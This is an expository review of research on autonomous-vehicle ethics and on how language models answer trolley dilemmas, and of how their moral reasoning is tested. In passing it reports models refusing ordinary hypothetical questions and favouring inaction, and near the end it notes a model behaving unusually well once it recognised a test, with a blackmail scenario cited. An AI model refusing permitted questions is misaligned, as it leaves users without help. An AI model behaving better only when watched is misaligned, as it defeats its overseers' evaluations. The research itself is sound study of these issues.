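*An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes a planner for these situations. For each path the car could take, the planner estimates the risk to each person, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. It then compares the paths by several principles at once: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, take account of who is responsible for the danger, and expose nobody to more than a maximum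 acceptable risk. The researchers tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios.

The table shows an invented choice between two ways of passing a cyclist, with risks in arbitrary units.

| | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| Pass wide | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 | 7 |

A planner that only minimised the total risk would pass close and leave the cyclist with nearly all of it. If it added the highest individual risk to the total, passing close would score 26 and passing wide 23, so it would pass wide. If the maximum acceptable risk were 5, it could do neither and would have to wait behind her. The calculation doesn't use the cyclist's age or job. Her risk is higher because she has no metal shell around her, so a collision would hurt her more.

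This approach avoids most of the objections to trolley cases, because it works with probabilities, applies to every journey and never requires the car to recognise a dilemma. But a designer still has to make moral choices about how much weight to give the highest individual risk relative to the total risk, and how much danger to accept for the sake of arriving on time. People's votes could help set those numbers, if researchers asked about small risks to everyone on the road instead of certain death for a few.

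## How language models answer trolley dilemmas

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi specifically to judge everyday situations. General-purpose chatbots also give moral verdicts when asked, so researchers have tested dozens of them on the trolley cases and the Moral Machine's scenarios. The studies' conclusions often conflict, partly because a small change in the question can reverse a model's answer.

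### A supposed utilitarian turn

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked whether a smarter ChatGPT becomes more utilitarian. They compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o, which answers straight away, and o1-mini, which first reasons through the problem in hidden text. They named the trolley problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and told the model to reply only with yes or no and the number of deaths. In the switch case, o1-mini gave the utilitarian answer 99% of the time and GPT-4o 42%. In the footbridge case, the figures were 40% and 0%. The researchers wondered whether better reasoning makes models more susceptible to moral arithmetic.

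In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested this idea of a "utilitarian turn" by repeating the experiment and then changing the wording. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he used two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. He added GPT-4o-mini, a small non-reasoning model that had been available to Pfeffer and colleagues. He gave each model each wording 100 times. The table shows how often the models answered yes, meaning that the user should pull the lever or push the man, or that it was permissible to do so.

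| | Original wording | "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | Case described, not just named | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switch** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| **Footbridge** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
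| o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

The switch results don't support a utilitarian turn. GPT-4o-mini does not reason before answering, yet it always answered yes to the original question, and GPT-4o almost always did once the question included a description of the case or was about what was permissible. The footbridge results give the idea some support, since both reasoning models answered yes more often than GPT-4o. But the size of the difference depended on the wording, and with three of the four wordings o3 answered yes less than 10% of the time.

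Some of these wordings differ in meaning. A person can think that a bystander is permitted to push the man but not obliged to, so GPT-4o-mini's answers about the footbridge are not strictly contradictory. Describing a case instead of naming it doesn't change the question in this way, yet that alone moved o3-mini from 2% to 71%.

GPT-4o-mini may not have been judging the switch case. It had always answered yes to pulling the lever, but when Himmelreich asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?", it answered "Yes, don't pull the lever" 91% of the time. The other three models hardly ever gave contradictory answers like these.

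The answers also changed over time. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o answered yes to the original switch question in 30% of 1,000 attempts. On 14 March, the same version of the model answered yes in 14% of 100 attempts. If the true rate were still 30%, fewer than one in a thousand samples of that size would have a rate that low. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model, but he did not record the identifier that might have confirmed this.

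### Separating refusals from verdicts

A study that reports only the share of utilitarian answers does not distinguish a model that says pulling the lever is wrong from one that replies "I can't answer that".

In 100 attempts at the original switch question, GPT-4o answered yes 14 times and no 17 times, refused 21 times, and discussed the dilemma without giving a verdict 48 times. Himmelreich concludes that its low score came from safety refusals rather than a moral objection to pulling the lever. He thinks the request for personal advice triggered those refusals.

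The figures only partly support this explanation. If GPT-4o had a settled utilitarian view that was masked by its refusals, nearly all of its clear answers should have been "yes", but fewer than half were. In a supplementary test, Himmelreich changed "Should I" to "Should you". GPT-4o then gave a clear answer 97% of the time, answering "no" in 59% of cases and "yes" in 38%. The wording therefore affects which answer GPT-4o gives as well as how often it gives a clear one.

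The reasoning models' answers to the footbridge case changed in both ways too. The last column of this table leaves out the refusals.

| | Yes | No | Refused | Yes as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, original wording | 2 | 12 | 86 | 14% |
| o3-mini, case described | 71 | 29 | 0 | 71% |
| o3, original wording | 5 | 40 | 55 | 11% |
| o3, case described | 43 | 27 | 30 | 61% |

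Describing the case reduced refusals, but it also shifted the answers from a clear majority against pushing to a clear majority in favour. The percentage in the first row is rough because it is based on only 14 clear answers.

In 28 of its refusals to answer the footbridge question in Pfeffer and colleagues' data, o1-mini responded as if someone were in a real crisis and suggested mental health services. That is a sensible response to a stranger who asks whether to push somebody off a bridge, but it doesn't show whether the model would judge the push wrong.

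Researchers disagree about how to score refusals. Himmelreich counts them separately and argues that they are not evidence of a moral stance. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, treats a refusal as a choice not to intervene, because doing nothing has foreseeable consequences. Under that rule, 86% of GPT-4o's replies to the original switch question would count as leaving the five to die. Which treatment is better depends on the model's role. If the model controls the switch, a refusal lets five people die, but if it is advising a bystander, he can still decide for himself.

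### Switching reasoning on and off

GPT-4o and o3 differ in much more than reasoning, so comparing them is a poor test of what reasoning does. Many newer models let the user turn reasoning on or off. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral questions to five such models with reasoning on, and again with it off or at its lowest setting. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, the newest of which came out in spring 2026. Fifteen of the questions were trolley cases or closely related dilemmas.

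Reasoning changed the verdict on 1% of the questions for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the models sometimes gave different verdicts when Madur repeated a question in the same mode. Each model also had to name the ethical theory behind its answer. Reasoning changed the theory they named more often than the verdict, but did not consistently move them towards utilitarianism.

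All five models approved of pulling the lever in the switch case. Without reasoning, they disagreed on 21 questions, including versions of the footbridge case. On these questions, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed. With reasoning, the average rose to 6.7, though Madur doesn't regard this increase as firmly established.

Madur's test is better controlled than Pfeffer and colleagues' comparison, but it doesn't rule out larger effects from longer reasoning. Madur used light reasoning settings, and Claude averaged only 33 tokens of reasoning, about a sentence or two, while Qwen averaged 2,639. Madur also asked each question only three times in each mode.

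There is some evidence that reasoning models choose to save more lives than ordinary models do. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 scenarios in which a driverless car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. They compared six reasoning models with similar ordinary models, which they told to think step by step. When the groups differed in size, the reasoning model saved more lives in all six pairs. DeepSeek R1 saved 96% of the extra lives it could have saved, and DeepSeek V3 saved 94%. The difference was larger for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which saved 58% in its original version and 87% in a reasoning version.

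These results look more like a shift toward utilitarian judgement than Madur's do. But the scenarios, like those in the original Moral Machine, never required the car to use a person as a means, so the results cannot show whether reasoning makes a model more willing to do that.

Samway and colleagues also used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the reasons models gave into 16 types. Half the types were consequentialist, meaning based on outcomes, such as saving the most lives. The other half were deontological, meaning based on duties, rights or fairness, such as valuing everyone equally.

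| | Consequentialist reasons | Extra lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first, then reasons | about 62% | 64% |
| Reasons first, then verdict | about 53% | 79% |

Samway and colleagues say that models' reasoning before a verdict tends to favour deontological principles, but on average it still leaned slightly towards outcomes. Surprisingly, the models' choices saved more lives when their reasoning mentioned outcomes less. This may be partly because counting everyone equally is a good reason to save the larger group, and models that cited equality more often tended to save more lives. A model's choice to save more people is therefore weak evidence of utilitarian reasoning. The researchers suspect that the reasons models give after a verdict are often justifications for a choice made on other grounds.

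### Exaggerated preferences and arbitrary labels

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) covers 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. Each model judged between 5,000 and 50,000 crash scenarios based on the Moral Machine, choosing "Case 1" or "Case 2" each time. The researchers measured the models' preferences on the same scale as the original experiment.

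Many models shared the public's main preferences but held them more strongly. The table compares versions of GPT-4 with the Moral Machine's human participants.

| Preference for sparing | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | above 0.9 | 0.6 |
| More lives over fewer | above 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Women over men | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A score of 0.6 means sparing the favoured side about 80% of the time, and 0.9 means about 95%. Comparing GPT-4 with the human average may make it look more extreme than it is, because the average combines people who disagree with each other. A single person who always saved the larger group would score 1. But if every car used the same model, their decisions would vary less than people's do, and the cars could spare women fairly consistently even though the public only mildly prefers this.

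Among models whose size is public, larger ones tended to be closer to human preferences. Updates did not reliably bring models closer. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash had a preference of 0.7 for sparing passengers, and the next had an equally strong preference for sparing pedestrians.

Oh and Demberg (2025) challenge this line of research in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They re-examined an earlier study by Takemoto, which supplied the larger survey's prompts and method of generating scenarios. Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' choices, often reversing them. Swapping the two labels without changing the scenarios also had a notable effect on the choices.

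Oh and Demberg also found that the scenarios did not distribute characters evenly between the labels. Suppose a model always answers "Case 1", whatever the story, and Case 1 spares the young in 60% of scenarios and the old in 40%. The analysis would then report a preference of 0.2 for the young, although age had no effect on the model's answers. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, they found that some models chose more or less at random on several factors.

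Oh and Demberg's conclusion that earlier claims about models' moral judgements do not hold seems too strong for the largest effects. A model that always chose "Case 1" would score above 0.9 for saving humans only if nearly all the scenarios put the human survivors under that label. GPT-4's preference for humans over pets is therefore probably real, but its weaker preferences need checking with balanced scenarios and several sets of labels. Oh and Demberg also found that models were accurate across different wordings when there was no real dilemma, which suggests that labels matter most when the two sides are closely matched.

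### Models told which ethics to follow

Labels are irrelevant to the moral question, but a user may also tell a model what to value. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on 27 cases from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online collection where people have cast over 100 million votes. They told each model that it was an ethics expert and gave it one of nine principles to follow, or none. They also told the models to answer without evasion and turned off safety filters where they could, so the study shows what models choose when discouraged from refusing. The table gives the results for five of the ten conditions.

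| Principle | Pulled the lever | Explanation contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| None | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 7% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% |

Pulling the lever is not always the utilitarian choice in these cases. In one, the choice is whether to divert the trolley from a good citizen to a criminal, and in another, whether to give up one's life savings to save five people. The figures therefore show how easily instructions change a model's answers, not how utilitarian the model is.

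Telling the models to follow deontology hardly changed how often they acted, but it made their explanations contradict their answers more often than any other condition did. According to Ding and colleagues, a model would sometimes state a rule against harming innocent people and then choose by counting lives. Users therefore can't assume that a model will apply a principle just because they specify it in a prompt.

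The language of the question may also matter. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which Jin and colleagues gave 19 models Moral Machine scenarios in 112 languages and found inconsistent judgements. Translation problems may explain some of the inconsistency, but it could also reflect real disagreement between cultures, since the preferences of the Moral Machine's human participants varied by country.

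### A preference for inaction and for "no"

Trolley cases are so well known that models may handle them differently from ordinary moral problems. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments with more realistic dilemmas, which Cheung, Maier and Lieder published that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with 285 Americans on 13 dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work.

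The models had a stronger bias towards inaction than people did, even when acting might help more people. They also tended to answer "no" however the researchers framed the question. If a nurse asks a chatbot, "Should I report my colleague?", either bias would lead it to answer "no". If she asks, "Should I keep quiet?", the bias towards inaction would lead it to answer "yes", but the bias towards "no" would still lead it to answer "no". Researchers therefore have to ask the question both ways to tell the two biases apart.

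A second experiment tested the models and 474 more people on logically equivalent versions of each dilemma. The models showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. In a third experiment, the models showed both biases again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to spend time with a partner or with friends.

A chatbot giving advice can sometimes be justified in favouring inaction, because it has only one side of the story and an accusation is hard to take back. These reasons don't justify a tendency to answer "no", which makes the advice depend on how the nurse phrases her question.

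Neither bias appears in every test. GPT-4o chose to act every time Himmelreich described the switch case, recommending that the lever be pulled, and GPT-4o-mini tended to answer "yes". A correction that works for one model or set of questions could therefore make another worse.

In the last experiment, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases. Neither bias appeared in the version trained only to predict text or in Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This evidence comes from one family of models, but it suggests that rewarding a chatbot for answers people like can make its moral advice less consistent. Samway and colleagues found that models consistently saved more lives after the same sort of training, which uses people's preferences between answers.

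### A stable disposition or a new answer each time

A model whose answers vary this much might have a stable disposition to judge a case one way, hidden by refusals, labels and awkward questions, or it might have no settled view and put together an answer from whatever the prompt brings up. Himmelreich describes both possibilities and says that his data can't show which is correct.

Some answers are stable. GPT-4o answered no to pushing the man 97% to 100% of the time with all four wordings. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapts a questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes and finds consistent moral preferences across 15 models, and these preferences differ from those of both the public and moral philosophers. Madur reworded ten scenarios and expected newer models to be less consistent, but every model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine. Ten pairs are too few to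 estimate a rate precisely.

Madur's result offers limited reassurance because every question used the same answer format. A model could cope well with a reworded story and still be sensitive to how it has to answer. Oh and Demberg, by contrast, changed the labels on the options, and the largest changes Himmelreich found came from describing the case or asking about permissibility.

The second interpretation better fits the footbridge results for o3-mini and o3. Describing the case made both models much more likely to approve of pushing, even with refusals excluded. Anyone who argues that the original wording distorts a stable disposition has to explain why the described version reveals that disposition and why o3's 9% on the permissibility question doesn't. Himmelreich doesn't claim that any of his wordings reveals a true disposition.

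Better experiments could separate the two interpretations. If a model has a stable disposition, each wording should have a predictable effect on its answers. Researchers could measure how asking about permissibility changes the model's answers in ten cases, then use that effect to predict its answers in an eleventh. If such predictions repeatedly failed, researchers would have little reason to think that a single disposition produced the answers.

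Researchers could also vary the number of people saved, which matters morally. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether to push one man to save five people, but "yes" once the number reaches about 50. If the answer changes at about 50 however the question is worded, the model has something like a stable trade-off. If it changes at 10 with one wording and 1,000 with another, the answer depends heavily on the wording. If researchers ran these tests on a downloaded model, a company couldn't change the software around it halfway through, as may have happened with GPT-4o.

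Researchers could look for a third kind of evidence inside the model: a pattern of activations that predicts the verdict across different wordings. They could then steer the model along that pattern to see whether the verdicts change together. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) is an exploratory study of one small model's internal workings that also codes its replies to 31 trolley prompts. Several replies gave no verdict and stated that there was no one right answer, but included a self-reported confidence rating of 8. Researchers looking for the model's moral disposition would have to allow that it may not have one in some cases.

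Even stable answers might be memorised. Madur points out that the classic trolley cases are almost certainly in the models' training data, so the models may agree about the switch case because they have learned the usual answer. Himmelreich worries that such a default would ignore the details of the case, yet reach many users who are inclined to trust it. One check is to swap the groups, so that the five people are on the side track and one man is on the main track. A model that still recommends pulling the lever has matched the familiar story but failed to account for who would die.

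## Testing the reasons behind a model's verdict

A correct verdict on a famous dilemma is weak evidence of moral judgement, even if the model has not memorised the dilemma, because the wording already indicates much of what matters. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) describe how people who write dilemmas keep the relevant details and leave out the rest. Words such as "steal" and "save" show what is at stake, and the closing question makes clear that somebody has to choose. A trolley story gives the number of people on each track but not the colour of the trolley, so a reader can safely assume that the number matters.

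Nearly all tests of moral judgement in language models use ready-made cases like this. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found only one possible exception. They compare the practice to doing 99% of the work for the model and then marking it on the last 1%. All but one of the papers tested the model's verdicts, and about half also asked for its reasons, but none checked whether those reasons had led to the verdict.

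### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model shows moral performance when it produces morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence when it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations.

Suppose a walker asks two chatbots about the injured man on the hill path, and both advise her to help him. She then adds that he is an actor rehearsing a scene and isn't hurt. One chatbot withdraws its advice, while the other still explains how to splint his leg. Both gave good advice at first, but only the first chatbot's advice depended on the man being injured. This leaves open whether a chatbot has to feel anything to respond to an injury.

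The difference matters in practice because nobody can test a model on every situation it will meet. If its good answers depend on the right considerations, they are more likely to stay good when the situation changes. Haas and colleagues therefore think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably once many people use it.

They name three problems with testing for it. The most obvious is that a model can imitate without understanding. Models' training data includes the standard moral tests and commentary on them, and models are good at predicting what people want to hear. In an interview with the university magazine UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper, notes that many people prefer an AI's moral reasoning to that of the *New York Times* ethics column, but he thinks plausible advice is not enough to establish expertise.

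Another problem is that many considerations interact. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party. A competent model has to take that into account while ignoring irrelevant details, such as whether the lie is told on a Monday. The last problem is that reasonable people disagree, both within and between cultures. A test that accepts only one answer to each question would mark some of them wrong, and a model could pass it by learning the views of whoever wrote the answers.

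May doesn't believe current models have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that the best models nearly always give a more sensible answer to a moral question than most people would. These views are compatible, because a model could give sensible answers without having moral competence.

### Relevant features among irrelevant ones

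Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can work out for themselves what matters morally. They began with 12 short stories from published collections, such as one about a doctor who has only enough medicine to save either a child or an elderly person. Six models each listed up to five morally relevant features of every story, gave them weights that added up to 100, and explained why each mattered. They then recommended an action and listed any further information that might be relevant. Members of the public did the same, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each story. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs.

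On these stories, no model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five tasks. Four models did better than the humans at identifying relevant features, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five tasks.

For a second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished stories. They removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. In one story, a volunteer called Ethan visits a family who want to adopt a rescue cat. The day is warm, it has rained recently, and a train passes. The three children are thin, and their clothes are threadbare and full of small holes. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw. She tells him not to mention it to anyone else. The question is what Ethan should do next, and the wording does not identify the children's welfare as the main concern.

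The table shows the results for the first task as the chance that a rater would prefer the model's list of relevant features to the human one. A dash means there was no statistically clear difference.

| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
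| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than the humans at weighting the features. There were no clear differences in giving reasons or reaching conclusions, and Gemini was better at noticing missing information.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that existing tests may greatly overestimate models' moral reasoning. The direction of their results supports this, but the stories in the second experiment both included irrelevant details and were new to the models. The models may have done worse because of the extra details or because they had not seen similar stories in training. Testing them on the same new stories with and without the extra details would separate these effects. The raters also differed, with most living in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second.

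The raters may not have been good judges of moral skill either. They rated answers from professional philosophers no higher than answers from the public. Philosophers may be no better at this, or the raters may have been unable to tell the difference. In the version Kilov and colleagues published in 2026, an average of 72% of raters in the first experiment agreed with the majority on each comparison. With about 12 raters per comparison, random choices would produce an average majority of just over 60%. All six models are also now old, so the results are more useful for designing tests than for judging what current models can do.

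### Marking answers against philosophers' lists

Judging a model's reasoning requires a standard of good reasoning. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had professional philosophers write a marking scheme, or rubric, for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each rubric lists points that a good analysis should make and faults it should avoid, weighted by importance. A language model then judges whether the tested model's answer meets each criterion.

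Suppose a rubric has three points, worth 3, 2 and 1, and one fault worth −2. An answer that makes the first and third points and avoids the fault earns 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 out of 8, or 75%. Two answers that reach opposite verdicts can both earn credit this way, which suits questions where reasonable people disagree.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) marked answers from 13 models using the original rubrics for the 500 public dilemmas. The scores ranged from 63% to 75%, lower than the models' fluent answers might suggest.

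Zhu and Lazar think these scores underestimate the models. A good answer to a dilemma doesn't mention everything that could be relevant, so a model may recognise points that it leaves out. They therefore had models write rubrics, as the philosophers had done, and used the benchmark's judge model to count how many of the philosophers' points each rubric included. The table gives results for five of the seven models on 100 dilemmas.

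| Model | Score for its own analysis | Human points captured by its rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 86% |

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the human-written criteria broke the benchmark's rules. Chiu and colleagues had asked for criteria that most good answers would meet, not ones tied to a single line of argument. One criterion, for a dilemma about taking medication, required the answer to explain that refusing would leave the therapist with "an unclear path forward". Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite criteria that were too narrow, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro check the results. The rewritten medication criterion only requires the answer to address the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on future treatment. They changed 44% of the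 11,450 criteria, and the average score rose from 71% to 89%.

### Weaknesses in the reply

The complaint about narrow criteria is fair, but rewriting the criteria made them easier to meet, so higher scores were almost guaranteed. Among five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely, scores on the changed criteria rose from 52–59% to 94–97%. The small model Gemma 3 4B finished about one point behind Claude Opus 4.6. When such different models score nearly the same, moral reasoning might be easy for all of them, or the test might no longer measure much.

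The unchanged criteria are better evidence for Zhu and Lazar's view, because the same five models met 84% to 88% of them. But a criterion was kept only if the judges thought most good answers would meet it, so these are likely to be the easy ones.

The rubric-writing results have a similar weakness. Llama 3.1 8B captured more of the human points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its own analyses of dilemmas were far worse. Models had to list at least 20 criteria, and a long list of sensible general points may match much of any human rubric. This could be checked by comparing each human rubric with a model's rubric for a different dilemma. If that captured 60% of the points, a score of 89% would be much less impressive. A cruder comparison of wording, on all 500 dilemmas, found no close match in the models' rubrics for 47% of the human points. It probably missed points that the models had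 worded differently, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the matching method.

Language models also did nearly all the judging. GPT-5.4 was a competitor, but it also decided which human criteria were too narrow and wrote their replacements. Zhu and Lazar compared three judge models from different companies, and all three rated the human rubrics as less general than the models' rubrics. But this agreement is limited reassurance, because the judges may share a bias towards model-written text. The three judges unanimously failed only 24% of the human criteria in that comparison, well below the 44% that Zhu and Lazar changed. Philosophers who didn't know who had written each criterion would be better judges.

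Zhu and Lazar also found that, on 100 dilemmas, the models' rubrics contained more than twice as many unique points as the human ones. Almost half of the models' unique points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some readers may not count these as moral considerations. Models and humans contributed about the same number of unique points on harms and benefits. In one case, a journalist is asked to celebrate a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the human rubric included the points that the other members may be blameless and that somebody else may write the article if she refuses. GPT-5.4's rubric added the point that she should consult an editor. The human points are more specific to the case and arguably more useful for deciding it.

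Most importantly, a model can list considerations without being able to weigh them. It can list the article's possible benefit to the singer and the possible damage to the journalist's career from refusing, but have no good way to decide between them. Zhu and Lazar believe their results support the view that models can weigh considerations, but they accept that rubrics cannot test whether the final recommendation follows from the analysis. They also point out that nobody has given people the same task, so no one knows whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a thoughtful person would get.

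Their reply therefore does more to weaken the case that models are bad at moral reasoning than to establish that they are good at it. Lazar also worked on Kilov and colleagues' study, and the two results are consistent, because a model can state many moral considerations and still fail to identify which ones apply when irrelevant details have not been removed from the story.

### Stated reasons and chosen actions

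A model's polished explanation might also have little to do with its choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. They sorted the explanations by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that would save his dying wife and has to decide whether to steal it. People at the lowest stages think about punishment and self-interest. Those at stage 4, where most adults are, appeal to law and social order, and those at stages 5 and 6 appeal to abstract principles such as a universal right to life.

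The judge model put 86% of the responses at stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% for people. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Asking the models to reason step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to sound morally mature without the development that normally produces such language.

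They may be right about the language, since people who rate chatbots' answers tend to reward talk of rights and dignity. But a similar style in every dilemma doesn't show that the models ignored the differences between the dilemmas. A person with firm principles would also appeal to principles each time. The models nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise cases, and nearly always followed it in a case about whether a doctor should tell the truth, so something in their processing must have distinguished these cases.

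Kasat and colleagues then compared the models' explanations with their actions. The two mostly matched, but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave a high-stage explanation for an action that the researchers considered typical of a lower stage. The researchers call this a logical inconsistency.

Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can support either action at any stage. Heinz might refuse to steal because he fears prison or because he believes that everyone's rights deserve equal respect. A doctor who tells a patient the truth out of respect for her autonomy has followed a rule for a principled reason. Part of the analysis treats rule-breaking as the choice that fits high-stage reasoning, so it would count the doctor as inconsistent. Ding and colleagues' models provide clearer evidence of a mismatch between reasoning and action, because they sometimes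 gave answers that broke a rule they had just produced.

Even when the reasons a model gives match its action, it may have chosen for other reasons, as Samway and colleagues suspected. Kasat and colleagues accept that their method can't show what happens inside a model.

### Emotion that has nothing to do with the case

Another approach is to change something that ought not to matter and see whether the verdict changes. Shaw and colleagues did this in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). Zhu and Lazar report that, in this study, incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

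This failure differs from sensitivity to labels or to the order of the options, because feelings are often morally relevant. A patient's fear of an operation is a reason to explain it slowly, but if the person asking about her treatment has just watched a sad film, his sadness is no reason to treat her differently. A model that has learned only that emotional language calls for a gentler answer will give one in both cases. The extra errors that Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made with sad users may have a similar cause.

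Making a model more responsive to emotion could make its moral judgement worse, unless it can also identify whose emotion it is and whether that emotion is relevant to the decision.

### What a better test would look like

A better test would start with unfamiliar cases. Haas and colleagues suggest questions that models cannot have seen and that undermine their ability to guess the expected answer, such as one about artificial insemination and tangled family relationships. Later models may train on these cases, so researchers would have to keep some private or write new ones for each test.

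Each case should also come in several versions that differ in only one feature, as Haas and colleagues recommend. Some changes would be morally relevant and others not. The table shows invented results for how often each of two models, given the case of Ethan's visit, advises him to seek help for the children.

| Version of the story | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| The children look healthy and well dressed | 5% | 70% |
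| A bus passes instead of a train | 90% | 60% |

The models look equally good on the original story alone. The other versions show that Model A's advice depends mainly on the children's condition, while Model B's hardly does and changes easily with irrelevant details. Those versions also test the models' stated reasons. If Model B's stated reason for concern is that the children are thin, but its advice is usually the same when they look healthy, their thinness was not the main reason for that advice.

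Researchers would have to choose the changes carefully. A seemingly irrelevant change, such as making the day cold instead of warm, matters to children in threadbare shirts. People will also disagree about some features, such as whether Ethan owes his boss obedience. Snoswell and colleagues propose judging models in such cases by whether they are reasonable. A reasonable model would give verdicts within the acceptable range, justify them adequately, treat similar cases alike and make only understandable mistakes. Two models could disagree about Ethan's boss and both meet this standard.

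Even the best pairs of stories end with a question about what somebody should do. This alerts the model to a moral problem, whereas an assistant at work would have to notice the problem without a prompt. Researchers could instead give a model Ethan's notes and ask it to file a report on the home's suitability for a cat, then see whether it mentions the children to anyone. Snoswell and colleagues recommend using the unedited information that a working agent would receive, not just the important moment. They also want to know whether models recognise when they need more information, which only three of the 69 papers tested.

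Brazilek and colleagues' travel-booking test already measures conduct in this way, though only for harm to animals. But a model that recognises such a test may behave unusually well, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail scenario. The tasks therefore have to look like ordinary work, and researchers should compare the results with records of how models behave outside tests.

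## Whether a system without feeling can be compassionate or judge morally

Suppose a model passed every test of this kind. It noticed the thin children in Ethan's notes, told someone who could help them, and behaved just as well when nobody was testing it. Several philosophers would still deny that it was compassionate or had made a moral judgement, because it feels nothing. Nobody can prove that it feels nothing, but these philosophers assume so and argue from there. They differ on whether a machine would fall short by lacking the right behaviour, the right functional state or felt experience.

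### Empathy and attention to one person

The simplest argument against machine empathy is short.

1. Empathising with someone requires feeling something in response to what they feel.
2. Machines feel nothing.
3. A machine can therefore only simulate empathy.

*Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being* (Graves and Compson, 2024) quotes Sherry Turkle's well-known argument that simulated thinking might be thinking, but "simulated feeling is never feeling". If empathy means affective empathy, and the change of state it involves has to be felt, then a system without feeling can't have empathy. But the argument concerns only felt experience and doesn't extend to compassion, which doesn't require sharing the other person's feeling.

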